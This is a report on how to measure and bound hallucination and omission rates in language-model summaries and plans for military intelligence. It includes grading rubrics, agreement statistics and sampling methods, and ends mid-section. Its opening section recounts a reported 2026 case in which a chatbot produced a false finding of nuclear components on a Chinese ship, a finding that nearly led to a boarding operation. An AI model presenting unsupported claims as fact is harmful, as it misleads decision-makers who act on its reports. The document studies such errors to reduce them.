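# Measuring and bounding errors in language-model summaries and plans for military and intelligence use

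## How language models are used for summaries and plans, and how they fail

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on very large collections of writing, and most people use them through chatbots. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use them for tasks such as summarizing large amounts of reporting and drafting plans. The models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false or has no basis in the documents the user supplied, and these errors read as fluently as the rest of the text.

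Measuring these errors means estimating how often they occur under stated conditions, and bounding them means putting an upper limit on the rate of failures too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose an intelligence staff uses a model to write 500 summaries a month, each with 40 factual claims, where a claim is the smallest statement a reader could check on its own. That makes 20,000 claims a month, far more than the staff could verify by hand. If the model gets 99% of them right, about 200 are still wrong.

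### The false report on a Chinese ship

The best-known failure so far became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described a document that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the document, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

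Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst in US special operations command queried a chatbot about intelligence reporting from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The military made plans to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials investigated the report, learned that a chatbot had helped to produce it, found the mistake, and called off the operation.

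This whole account rests on four unnamed sources who spoke to one outlet, CNN. According to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described the plan to intercept, but only two described the boarding party and only two the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

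CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside the government can check whether "entirely" is accurate. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. That may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The retellings also disagree about how the open and secret material was combined, which matters for locating the fault. In the Hindustan Times version the chatbot fused the two, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* places the signals intelligence in government databases. The Indian Express has the analyst feeding the mixture in. If the chatbot pulled intercepts from a database, somebody had connected it to that database, and the fault may lie in what it pulled. If the analyst pasted the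 material in, the chatbot did no search, so the fault lies in the text or in how the model used it.

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Feng (2026) reported Chinese analysts' reactions in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Global Times on 20 September. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, argued that AI's speed becomes a risk once it takes precedence over verification. Coverage up to that date contains no official statement from either government.

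The account comes from four people who spoke to two reporters, which is good sourcing for a news story but thin for an accident investigation. It is enough to show how a wrong sentence on an analyst's screen could plausibly reach an aircraft. We can't estimate how often that happens, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports went out that spring. One source told CNN that errors like the one involving the ship had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no count.

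### How widely the US military uses these tools

Intelligence agencies were interested in machine analysis well before chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that a Silicon Valley firm, under contract to study unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, used AI to get results far beyond those of human analysts working alone. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an early trial of generative AI during a Pacific deployment of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, about 2,500 service members on three ships. The Marines who sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats used generative AI for that work for the first time.

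The US military's use of language models has grown from an experiment on three ships to general availability. In July 2025 the US government awarded Google a $200 million contract to support AI at the Defense Department. About half a year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* lists the platform's advertised uses, which include deep research and formatting documents. The analyst in the ship case did roughly those two things, though it is not clear that the tool was GenAI.mil.

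In January 2026 Hegseth followed with an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", which orders the department to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American models at every classification level. More suppliers then joined. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal in February to use Grok, the model of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company.

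TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that the department later said more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Those users are more than four in ten of the people the strategy is meant to reach. Most of the prompts were presumably routine, but at that volume even a rare error can happen many times. If one in 10,000 of 20 million prompts led to a false statement that somebody acted on (the rate is invented), there would be 2,000 such statements in five months.

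The use of language models for planning and targeting is harder to observe from outside. The January strategy includes programmes for operational planning as well as intelligence. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and enabled the US to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. These figures do not show how much language models contributed, because targeting platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, also use image recognition and ordinary databases.

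US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. Veteran intelligence officials added that the tools increase the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model does not look up an answer and then phrase it. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare word, a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually many thousands of them. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

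$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. A 300-word summary takes several hundred such draws.

Suppose the text so far is "The manifest lists 40 drums of" and only four tokens could follow. The probabilities at $T = 1$ are invented, and the other two columns are calculated from them using the formula.

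| Next token | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lubricant | 82% | 60% | 43% |
| solvent | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| resin | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| uranium | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most probable token more often, and raising it has the opposite effect. If all 500 summaries in the monthly example contained this phrase, about 15 would report uranium at $T = 1$.

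Once a model has written "uranium", it predicts the next token from text that includes that word. In human writing, more about uranium usually follows the word, such as enrichment, centrifuges or sanctions. A single wrong word sampled by chance can therefore grow into a coherent paragraph whose sentences support one another. A reader who judges a report by its coherence will find nothing wrong.

Chance in sampling causes only some of these errors, and probably the ones that are easier to reduce. The model's probabilities describe how text tends to continue. Developers first train a model to predict existing writing, then to produce answers that people or automated checks rate highly. This makes true statements more likely in many settings, because they are common in the training text and raters prefer them. But no step in the calculation compares the word "lubricant" with the contents of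 a drum. Where the training text is sparse or misleading, the false token can be the most probable one, and lowering the temperature then makes the error more frequent.

Newer models often write out long working before the answer, which helps on many tasks. They generate this working by the same random sampling as the answer.

### What retrieval adds

A model's training data ends at some date and, unless the developer has arranged otherwise, includes no secret material. To write about this morning's intercepts, the model needs them in its prompt. An analyst can paste them in, or software can search a store of documents and add what it finds, which is called retrieval.

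In a common design, the software cuts every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector $q$ by the same method and compares it with each passage vector $d$, typically by computing the cosine of the angle between them, $q \cdot d / (\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert)$. It copies the closest ten or twenty passages into the prompt, along with the request and an instruction to answer from those passages. The language model then generates text as before.

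Retrieval improves on this by giving the model relevant, current text to draw on and letting the output cite passages that a reviewer can check. It also introduces new errors, because a passage on a similar subject is not always relevant. An intercept about a different ship with nearly the same name will score very well, while a report that corrects an earlier one may use different vocabulary and not be retrieved. Even when the prompt contains the right passages, instructing the model to answer from them only makes it more likely to do so. It can still fill a gap with whatever usually appears in such reports.

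Any of these could have produced the false claim about the cargo. The search might have retrieved an intercept about another vessel, or the model might have linked a harmless chemical on the manifest to a suspicious phrase in the signals material and reported the link as a finding. The public account does not show which cause was responsible. Each would need a different fix, which is one reason an organisation that wants to learn from such a case has to keep the prompt and the retrieved passages as well as the final report.

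### Four words for what goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, the only source for a summary is a port agent's note: "The freighter *Marisol* loaded 40 drums of industrial lubricant on 3 May. Inspectors did not open two containers." The agent misread a label, and the drums actually hold solvent. The ship flies the flag of Panama, which the note does not mention.

*Faithfulness* means that the output contains only claims its source documents support. A summary that begins "The Panamanian-flagged *Marisol*" is unfaithful because the note does not mention the ship's flag. The flag is correct in this case, but a model that adds details missing from its sources may give the wrong flag next time.

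*Factuality* is whether the output is true, whatever the sources say. "The *Marisol* loaded 40 drums of lubricant" is faithful to its source but false.

In this report, a *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. "The drums contain oil for uranium centrifuges" is both. This definition is wider than the usual one in the press, which is a credible-sounding falsehood, and it also covers the flag and lubricant examples. It includes errors that a model copied exactly from a source, because a commander who acts on such a statement is equally wrong whether the error came from the model or the source. The two narrower terms are used to decide whether to repair the model or the sources.

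An *omission* is something in the sources that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. A summary that reports the 40 drums but not the two unopened containers might be the most dangerous of these examples, even though it contains no unfaithful statement. Checking each sentence of the summary against the note will not reveal the omission, so someone has to start from the note and look for what is missing.

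None of these failures is unique to machines. CNN wrote of *components* of a nuclear weapons *programme*, which TechRadar's headline changed to "nuclear arms on board". CNN's text attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, but The Indian Express and TechRadar both attribute them to two. Bad sources also predate language models. Air Force Times relays CNN's reporting, from people briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command had created target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency material that did not show the school. A faithful summary of that material could still have been wrong about the school. The useful comparison is therefore between a model's error rate and that of the people and files it replaces, which organisations rarely know.

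The ship case shows why it matters which sources a checker uses. The analyst fed the output of the first AI step into a second. If the second step only rearranged that text into the standard format, a test of that step alone would have found no errors, because its output was faithful to its input. But the format made the chatbot's answer seem more credible, since decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. To catch this problem, a test has to compare the final document with the original intelligence rather than with any intermediate text.

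A course of action, meaning one candidate plan for achieving a military objective, contains factual claims about roads, stocks and enemy positions, and each can be unfaithful or false. It also proposes actions, and a proposal can be bad even if every statement in it is correct. Suppose a model drafts a resupply plan that sends 40-tonne fuel trucks over a bridge. The engineers' file gives the bridge a limit of 30 tonnes, but the plan never mentions the limit. The plan would fail because the trucks are too heavy for the bridge, even though each sentence about the trucks and the bridge would pass a fact-check.

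### Why conventional software is a poor guide

Many of the methods engineers have developed over decades to judge software reliability depend on faults being repeatable. If a conventional program miscalculates a fuel load for certain inputs, it will normally do so every time it receives them. A tester can reproduce the failure, fix the responsible line, and keep the failing case as a permanent test. Some faults, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, don't recur reliably, which makes them harder to reproduce and fix.

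A language model normally draws tokens at random, so the same request can yield a correct summary one time and a false one the next. A request that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single test, and its chance of passing ten in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A passed test is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a deterministic program such as a fuel calculator.

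One way to state the difference is to write the chance of failure in use as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is how often request $x$ comes up and $p(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on it. For most conventional software $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and testing is a hunt for the ones. For a language model $p(x)$ can be anything in between, so a tester has to estimate it by repetition as well as sample widely over $x$. The formula itself comes through intact, and so does a good deal of the statistics built around it. What does not survive is the habit of treating one pass as settling a case.

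Repairing a language model also differs from repairing a conventional program, because no single line of code caused the uranium error. The developer can retrain the model or the operator can reword the instructions, but either change also shifts the probabilities for every other request, usually by a little but occasionally by a lot. Earlier test results then describe a somewhat different system. Vendors also update hosted models on their own schedule, so a unit's test results can go out of date without anyone in the unit changing anything. When given an impossible input, a conventional program will often stop with an error message, whereas a language model will usually produce a well-formed paragraph.

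An operator can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the program always pick the most probable token. This is worth doing for some purposes, especially reconstructing an incident afterward, but on most commercial services it does not make the output perfectly repeatable. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, so the result can vary with the order of addition, which can depend on how many other users' requests the hardware is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is picked, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. The prompt also varies, because newly added documents change what retrieval puts in it and two analysts seldom word the same question the same way.

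Even perfect repeatability would only make the errors consistent. If a model's most probable reading of a manifest is wrong, then at temperature zero every analyst who enters the same question gets that wrong reading, and repeating the query as a check will not reveal the error.

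## Deciding what counts as an error

To measure a model's error rate, two people who read the same summary must find roughly the same errors in it. Suppose a sentence states four facts and gets one of them, a date, wrong. One reader counts the whole sentence as false, another counts one wrong fact out of four, and a third counts no error because the date doesn't matter. All three positions are defensible, and they give error rates of 100%, 25% and zero. An organisation therefore has to write down its scoring rules before its graders (the people or programs that mark outputs as right or wrong) start work.

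### Scoring one summary

The port agent's note about the *Marisol*, discussed earlier, records 40 drums of industrial lubricant loaded on 3 May and two containers that inspectors did not open. A model might summarize the note as follows: "The Panamanian-flagged *Marisol* loaded 40 drums of industrial lubricant on 13 May. The cargo is probably routine."

The grader starts by writing down the decision that the summary serves, in this case whether to ask the next port to search the ship. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent, an early authority on intelligence analysis, treated usefulness to the decision-maker as a key test of an assessment. How much each mistake matters also depends on the decision. A mistake about the ship's flag matters little for a port search, but it could matter a great deal if the commander were deciding whether to board the ship at sea, because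 a navy generally needs the flag state's consent to board a merchant ship on the high seas.

The grader then splits the summary into claims. The first sentence contains four claims, covering the flag, the number of drums, their contents and the date. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the grader replaces "it" with the ship's name and keeps every qualifier. "The agent reported 40 drums" and "the ship loaded 40 drums" are different claims, and a summary that turns the first into the second has dropped the attribution to the agent. A word such as "because" adds a separate claim, since two facts can be true and the link between them false. Claim error rates for two systems are comparable only if the graders split both systems' output by the same rules.

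Splitting text into a list of bare claims also removes its authoritative tone. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that this tone may lead analysts to give AI-written assessments too much weight.

For each claim, the grader looks for a supporting passage in the sources. The grader can start with the model's own citation, but it may lead to a real document with nothing relevant in it. The grader then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and grades each error by severity. An error is severe if it could change the decision, moderate if it would not but someone would have to correct it before using the summary for anything else, and minor otherwise.

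| Claim or omission | Passage in the note | Mark | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship flies Panama's flag | None | Unsupported | Minor |
| The ship loaded 40 drums | "loaded 40 drums" | Supported | |
| The drums hold industrial lubricant | "industrial lubricant" | Supported | |
| Loading took place on 13 May | "on 3 May" | Contradicted | Moderate |
| The cargo is probably routine | None | Unsupported | Severe |
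| *Two containers stayed closed* | "did not open two containers" | Omitted | Severe |

Three of the five claims fail. The grader can judge how severe an error is by replacing it with the correct information and asking whether a reasonable commander might then decide differently.

Doctors who grade summaries of patient records make a similar distinction between kinds of false claim. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a scoring form for summaries that language models write from hospital notes. Its rubric separates fabrication, where the model makes something up, from falsification, where it distorts something in the notes. One example of an error is a summary that reports COVID as a diagnosis when the patient had symptoms but turned out not to have it. The intelligence equivalent would be a summary that reports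 a suspected shipment as confirmed. Contradictions are usually easier to establish, because one passage is enough, whereas a grader who marks a claim unsupported has to check that no passage in the sources supports it.

To find omissions, a grader should list the facts that the decision requires from the sources before reading the summary, since anyone who reads the summary first will tend to look for what is already in it. Graders using PDSQI-9 classify an omission by whether the reader needs to act on the missing information. If a consultant recommends that the family doctor order a bone scan, leaving out the recommendation is a "pertinent" omission, because the doctor needs to act on it. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, leaving that out is only "potentially pertinent".

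Omissions also need their own denominator, because a missing fact is not one of the summary's claims. If the *Marisol* decision required four facts from the note and the summary left out one, the omission rate is 25%. Without the omission rate, a system could get a perfect claim score by writing very little.

### Turning Directive 203 into checks

US intelligence agencies already grade their own reports. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a reform law in 2004 that called for standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015, later amended), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on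 all available sources and consistent with nine "tradecraft" standards. It also requires each agency to run a programme that evaluates its products against these standards.

Four of the nine convert readily into checks on a generated summary.

| What the standard requires | Question for the grader | Failure in the *Marisol* summary |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the sources' quality and credibility | Can a reader trace each claim and judge its source? | Nothing reveals that it all rests on one port agent |
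| Expression of uncertainty | Does each probability word match the evidence, with a reason? | "Probably" has no stated basis |
| Separation of information from assumptions and judgements | Can a reader tell what came from a source? | The model's judgement looks like reporting |
| Analysis of alternatives | Does the summary offer another plausible explanation? | No mention of what the closed containers might hold |

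A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, specifies what a citation contains, including the page number where there is one, the classification and a description of the source. A program can check that those fields exist, but someone still has to read the cited page to check that it supports the claim. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI also standardised how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

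The uncertainty standard comes with numbers. ODNI requires analysts to choose from a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A model that rewrites "likely" as "very likely" has therefore made an error that a grader can mark, even though the sentence reads almost the same. Checking whether events that a system calls likely happen 55 to 80% of the time requires a separate calibration test. ODNI also forbids combining a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, because confidence refers to the evidence and likelihood refers to the event.

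Practice seems to be looser than the directive. A former practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the probability framework. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that graders should not assume "likely" in a source document means 55 to 80%. It is safer to check whether the summary kept the source's word.

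*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet the standards on judgements and alternatives. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose these two standards because they suit a basic test with a simple tool and a sample data set. He mentions a "recommended experiment" but reports no results, so the paper specifies a test and provides no evidence on whether any tool would pass.

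His main example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. The tool should be able to give those details without adding that the suspect drove "evasively". If it suggests counter-surveillance, it should label that as an interpretation and cite a source that describes such behaviour. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its findings. It should also offer a plausible second explanation, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it is weaker than the first.

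The condition about the driver makes a good test almost as written. A grader can run the tool on the original reports, add the correction, run it again and check whether the claim about evasion still appears in the output. McMahon's requirement that a judgement "make sense" is much harder to score, and two graders could easily disagree about it. He thought that AI tools might well meet the conditions, but he still wanted ODNI to amend the directive so that analysts who use them must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain it.

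Being able to explain a judgement matters because a generated report can look compliant without any analysis to support it. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a two-page assessment that names an attacker and uses the phrase "moderate confidence", but no reader can tell which source supports which sentence. If a person had written the assessment, a reviewer could ask them. A grader who only checks for the right phrases would pass the generated assessment.

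*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In verified intelligence, every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has looked for errors. No paper in the review demonstrates a language model doing all of this. In one study it covers, models could draft structured reports for the early stages of an investigation, but none wrote acceptable reports on the hard question of who was behind an attack.

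A US Air Force intelligence staff still treats verification as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, compared whole models on weighted measures of trustworthiness and called for research into an "Attribution Traceability Score". Such a score might help a buyer choose between models, but an analyst reading a particular report needs to know which of its claims have sources.

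### Faithful summaries of bad sources

The *Marisol* table marks the lubricant claim as supported, even though the drums hold solvent. Suppose the agent noticed the mistake and filed a correction on 5 May. If the retrieval software gave the model only the first note, the summary is faithful to what the model received but contradicts the correction in the agency's files. Graders must therefore agree which documents to compare the summary against. If they use only the passages in the prompt, they are testing the model's writing, and if they use everything the agency held, they are also testing the search.

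Deception is a harder problem because there may be no correction to find. If a smuggler relabelled the drums to fool the agent, all the evidence in the file could indicate lubricant. ODNI's sourcing standard suggests a partial remedy, since it lists possible deception and the age of information among the things a product should disclose. "A port agent, who had not opened the drums, reported lubricant" is true even if the drums hold solvent, and it shows the reader why the report could be wrong. The grader doesn't need to know what was in the drums to check whether the summary kept such warnings.

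Graders should score faithfulness and factuality separately. For example, they might check 1,000 claims (an invented figure) from closed cases in which the facts later became known.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the sources | 940 | 40 |
| Unfaithful | 10 | 10 |

Of the model's 1,000 claims, 20 (2%) were unfaithful to the sources and 50 (5%) were false. A perfectly faithful model would have avoided at most 10 of the false claims. The other 40 came from errors in the sources, so the agency would do better to spend its money on collection or on flagging old reports. The hallucination rate, which counts claims that are unfaithful, false or both, is 6%.

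PDSQI-9 scores only the first kind of failure. The rubric does not count a clinically implausible statement as a fabrication or a falsification if the model repeated it from the doctor's note. This makes sense for comparing models, since a model cannot re-examine the patient. A commander who acts on the summary also needs the second score, which is often unavailable, as with the Chinese ship's cargo. Graders should mark claims they cannot check as "unresolved" and publish how many there are, because silently dropping them would leave a score based only on the easy cases.

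### From claims to whole reports

The staff in the running example produces 500 summaries a month with 40 claims each. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a report contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{40} = 1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

About 165 of the 500 reports would contain an error. A supplier may therefore advertise 99% accuracy for a system in which a commander finds a mistake in every third report. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, the staff would need a claim error rate of about 0.13%, or one claim in 780.

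Errors in generated text are probably not independent. A model that misreads one intercept may get five claims wrong because of it. Clustering leaves the expected number of errors at 200 a month but packs them into fewer reports. If $n$ is the number of claims per report, $p$ the claim error rate and $m$ the average number of errors in those reports that have any, then

$$\text{share of reports with an error} = \frac{np}{m}$$

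If errors are independent, faulty reports average about 1.2 errors each ($m \approx 1.2$), which gives the 33%. If they average five errors each, the share falls to 8%, or 40 reports. At the extremes, the 200 errors could make every claim wrong in five reports or occur once each in 200 reports, so the claim error rate alone is compatible with anything from 1% to 40% of reports being faulty. An evaluator therefore has to record which report each error came from.

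One report with five errors that support one another may mislead readers more than five reports with one error each, even though fewer reports are faulty. When errors cluster, a reviewer who finds one has reason to recheck the whole report, because the other claims are more likely to be wrong than they would be if errors were independent. One source can also cause errors in a dozen reports at once, which widens the confidence interval around any measured error rate.

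If one error in 20 is severe, the staff issues about 10 severe errors a month, in at most 2% of its reports. That 2% is likely to be more useful than the 33% for deciding whether to use the system.

### Checking that the graders agree

All these rates depend on the graders, so an evaluator should have at least two of them mark the same claims without consulting each other. Suppose graders A and B each mark 200 claims:

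| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A: no error | 8 | 178 | 186 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

They agree on 186 of the 200, or 93%, which looks excellent. But most claims are fine, so two graders who marked errors at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

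$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Grader A marks 7% of claims as errors and grader B marks 8%, so $p_e = 0.07 \times 0.08 + 0.93 \times 0.92 \approx 0.86$ and kappa is about 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, at least one grader flagged 22 claims, but both flagged only eight of them. The error rate is therefore 4% if only claims flagged by both graders count as errors and 11% if claims flagged by either do, before allowing for the size of the sample.

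On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but these labels are conventions. Kappa also falls when errors are rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. If both graders had marked half the claims as errors, 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole table of the graders' judgments.

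Individual graders agree poorly on the quality of a whole report. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 human-written reports on a form based on ODNI's rating scale for Directive 203. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the reports rather than between the graders, and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.366 for a single grader, which they class as poor, 0.608 for the average of three graders, and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. They recommend at least three graders per report.

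The graders in that experiment were humanities graduates who had experience marking essays, and the reports they graded were about invented, self-contained problems. Professional evaluators might agree more, though Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder. They also found that dropping one ill-fitting criterion, on the use of visual information, raised the figure for three graders to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

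When graders disagree, the evaluator should go through the disputed claims with them. Often one grader missed a passage, and pointing to it resolves the dispute. If they read a rule differently, the evaluator rewrites the rule with an example and has both of them regrade every claim it affects. Some disputes will remain because the source is ambiguous. "The cargo is probably routine" might be one, since a grader could argue that a label reading "lubricant" is some support. A third grader can break the tie, but the evaluator should report how many claims needed a third grader.

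Training graders probably helps, though the evidence is weak. In *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, a study of reports on people's capacity for work, trained reviewers agreed 60.2% of the time and untrained ones 40.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graders in the Directive 203 experiment had two hours of training and practice and still scored only 0.366 individually. The evidence for adding graders is stronger. In *A comprehensive framework for legal dispute analysis*, ten legal experts who rated AI output had an intraclass correlation of 0.71 individually and 0.96 as a group. They agreed most about safety and harm and least about style, which is mildly encouraging for grading severity.

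### Testing the scoring form

A scoring form can have faults, and PDSQI-9 is a useful example of how to find them. Nine specialists, including doctors, software developers and data scientists, started with an established form for scoring notes that doctors write. Over three rounds, they dropped two of its criteria and added others, including one for citations. They then had three senior doctors try the revised form and fixed what the doctors found confusing.

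To test PDSQI-9 on summaries of known quality, the developers then had three models summarise the records of 200 patients and instructed them to make mistakes in many of the summaries. The form distinguished the deliberately flawed summaries from the best ones, but this was a fairly easy test, since real errors are subtler than deliberate ones. The developers also calculated in advance how many ratings they needed, trained the doctors on shared examples, and found no significant difference between junior doctors' scores and those of senior colleagues.

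Seven doctors produced 779 ratings. The headline intraclass correlation was 0.867, but another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.575, and for the criterion "Accurate" it was 0.394. Much of the gap arises because 0.867 describes the average of five graders. A standard formula links the reliability $r$ of one grader to the reliability $R$ of the average of $k$ graders:

$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

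Working backwards from 0.867 with $k = 5$ gives about 0.57 for one doctor, close to the alpha, and the same calculation gives 0.43 for "Accurate". A hospital that assigns one doctor to each summary should expect these lower figures. The developers add that most summaries scored high on accuracy, and such lopsided scores lower the agreement statistics, much as rare errors lower kappa. Agreement was highest on citations, at 0.765, perhaps because a grader can simply check whether a citation is there and correct.

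An intelligence staff could copy the method, but the form would need changes. PDSQI-9 gives a whole summary a mark from 1 to 5 on most criteria, and nobody can convert a 4 for accuracy into a claim error rate. The form is also slow to use, as the junior doctors took a median of about 11 minutes to read roughly 3,000 words of notes and grade one summary. At that pace, one grader would need over 90 hours a month to score all 500 summaries in the running example. If three graders each scored every summary, they would need about 270 hours in total.

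## Estimating an error rate from a test sample

One grader working at the hospital graders' pace of about 11 minutes a summary could mark 200 of the month's 500 summaries in about 37 hours. An evaluator who wants the error rate for all 500, or for next month's, has to estimate it from a sample like that. The evaluator first describes the requests the system will receive, then draws matching test requests, fixes the model and its settings, runs each request several times, has graders score the outputs, and computes an error rate with an interval around it.

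The closest thing to official US guidance on this work is AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It describes voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. In July a guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, still linked to the draft. In November NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about testing how much AI helps the people who use it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

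NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A benchmark question usually has one right answer, whereas a summary may make 40 claims and leave out any number of facts. An intelligence staff can therefore follow NIST's order of steps more easily than it can use benchmark scoring.

### Describing the requests

An operational profile describes the requests and sources a system will handle in use and how often each will occur. It supplies the weights $w(x)$ in the earlier formula for the chance of failure. If the system is already running, the evaluator can sort a few hundred logged requests into types and count them. But analysts who distrust the system on hard questions don't put those questions to it, so the logged requests will be easier than the ones it receives once a commander orders everyone to use it. A new system has no log, so the evaluator has to run a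 pilot or study the requests that analysts now send to one another.

For the running example, suppose the evaluator finds three types of request and draws 200 test requests in the same proportions. The figures are invented.

| Type of request | Share of use | Test requests | Reports with a severe error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine shipping and port activity | 70% | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Several reports on one event | 25% | 50 | 3 | 6% |
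| Sources that contradict each other | 5% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100% | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The evaluator should draw test items at random within each type. People who pick them by hand tend to pick clear ones because they are easier to grade. Each item also needs the documents that were available on the day of the request, including the irrelevant ones, or the test will skip the search step.

Ten requests say very little about how the system handles contradictory sources. The true rate there could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. One remedy is to test 60 such requests and then restore the proportions in the arithmetic. If $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ in use and $\hat p_k$ its measured error rate, the overall estimate is

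$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k \hat p_k$$

The evaluator then has to compute the interval for this weighted sum, since the simple formulas for a single count no longer apply.

### Running the system

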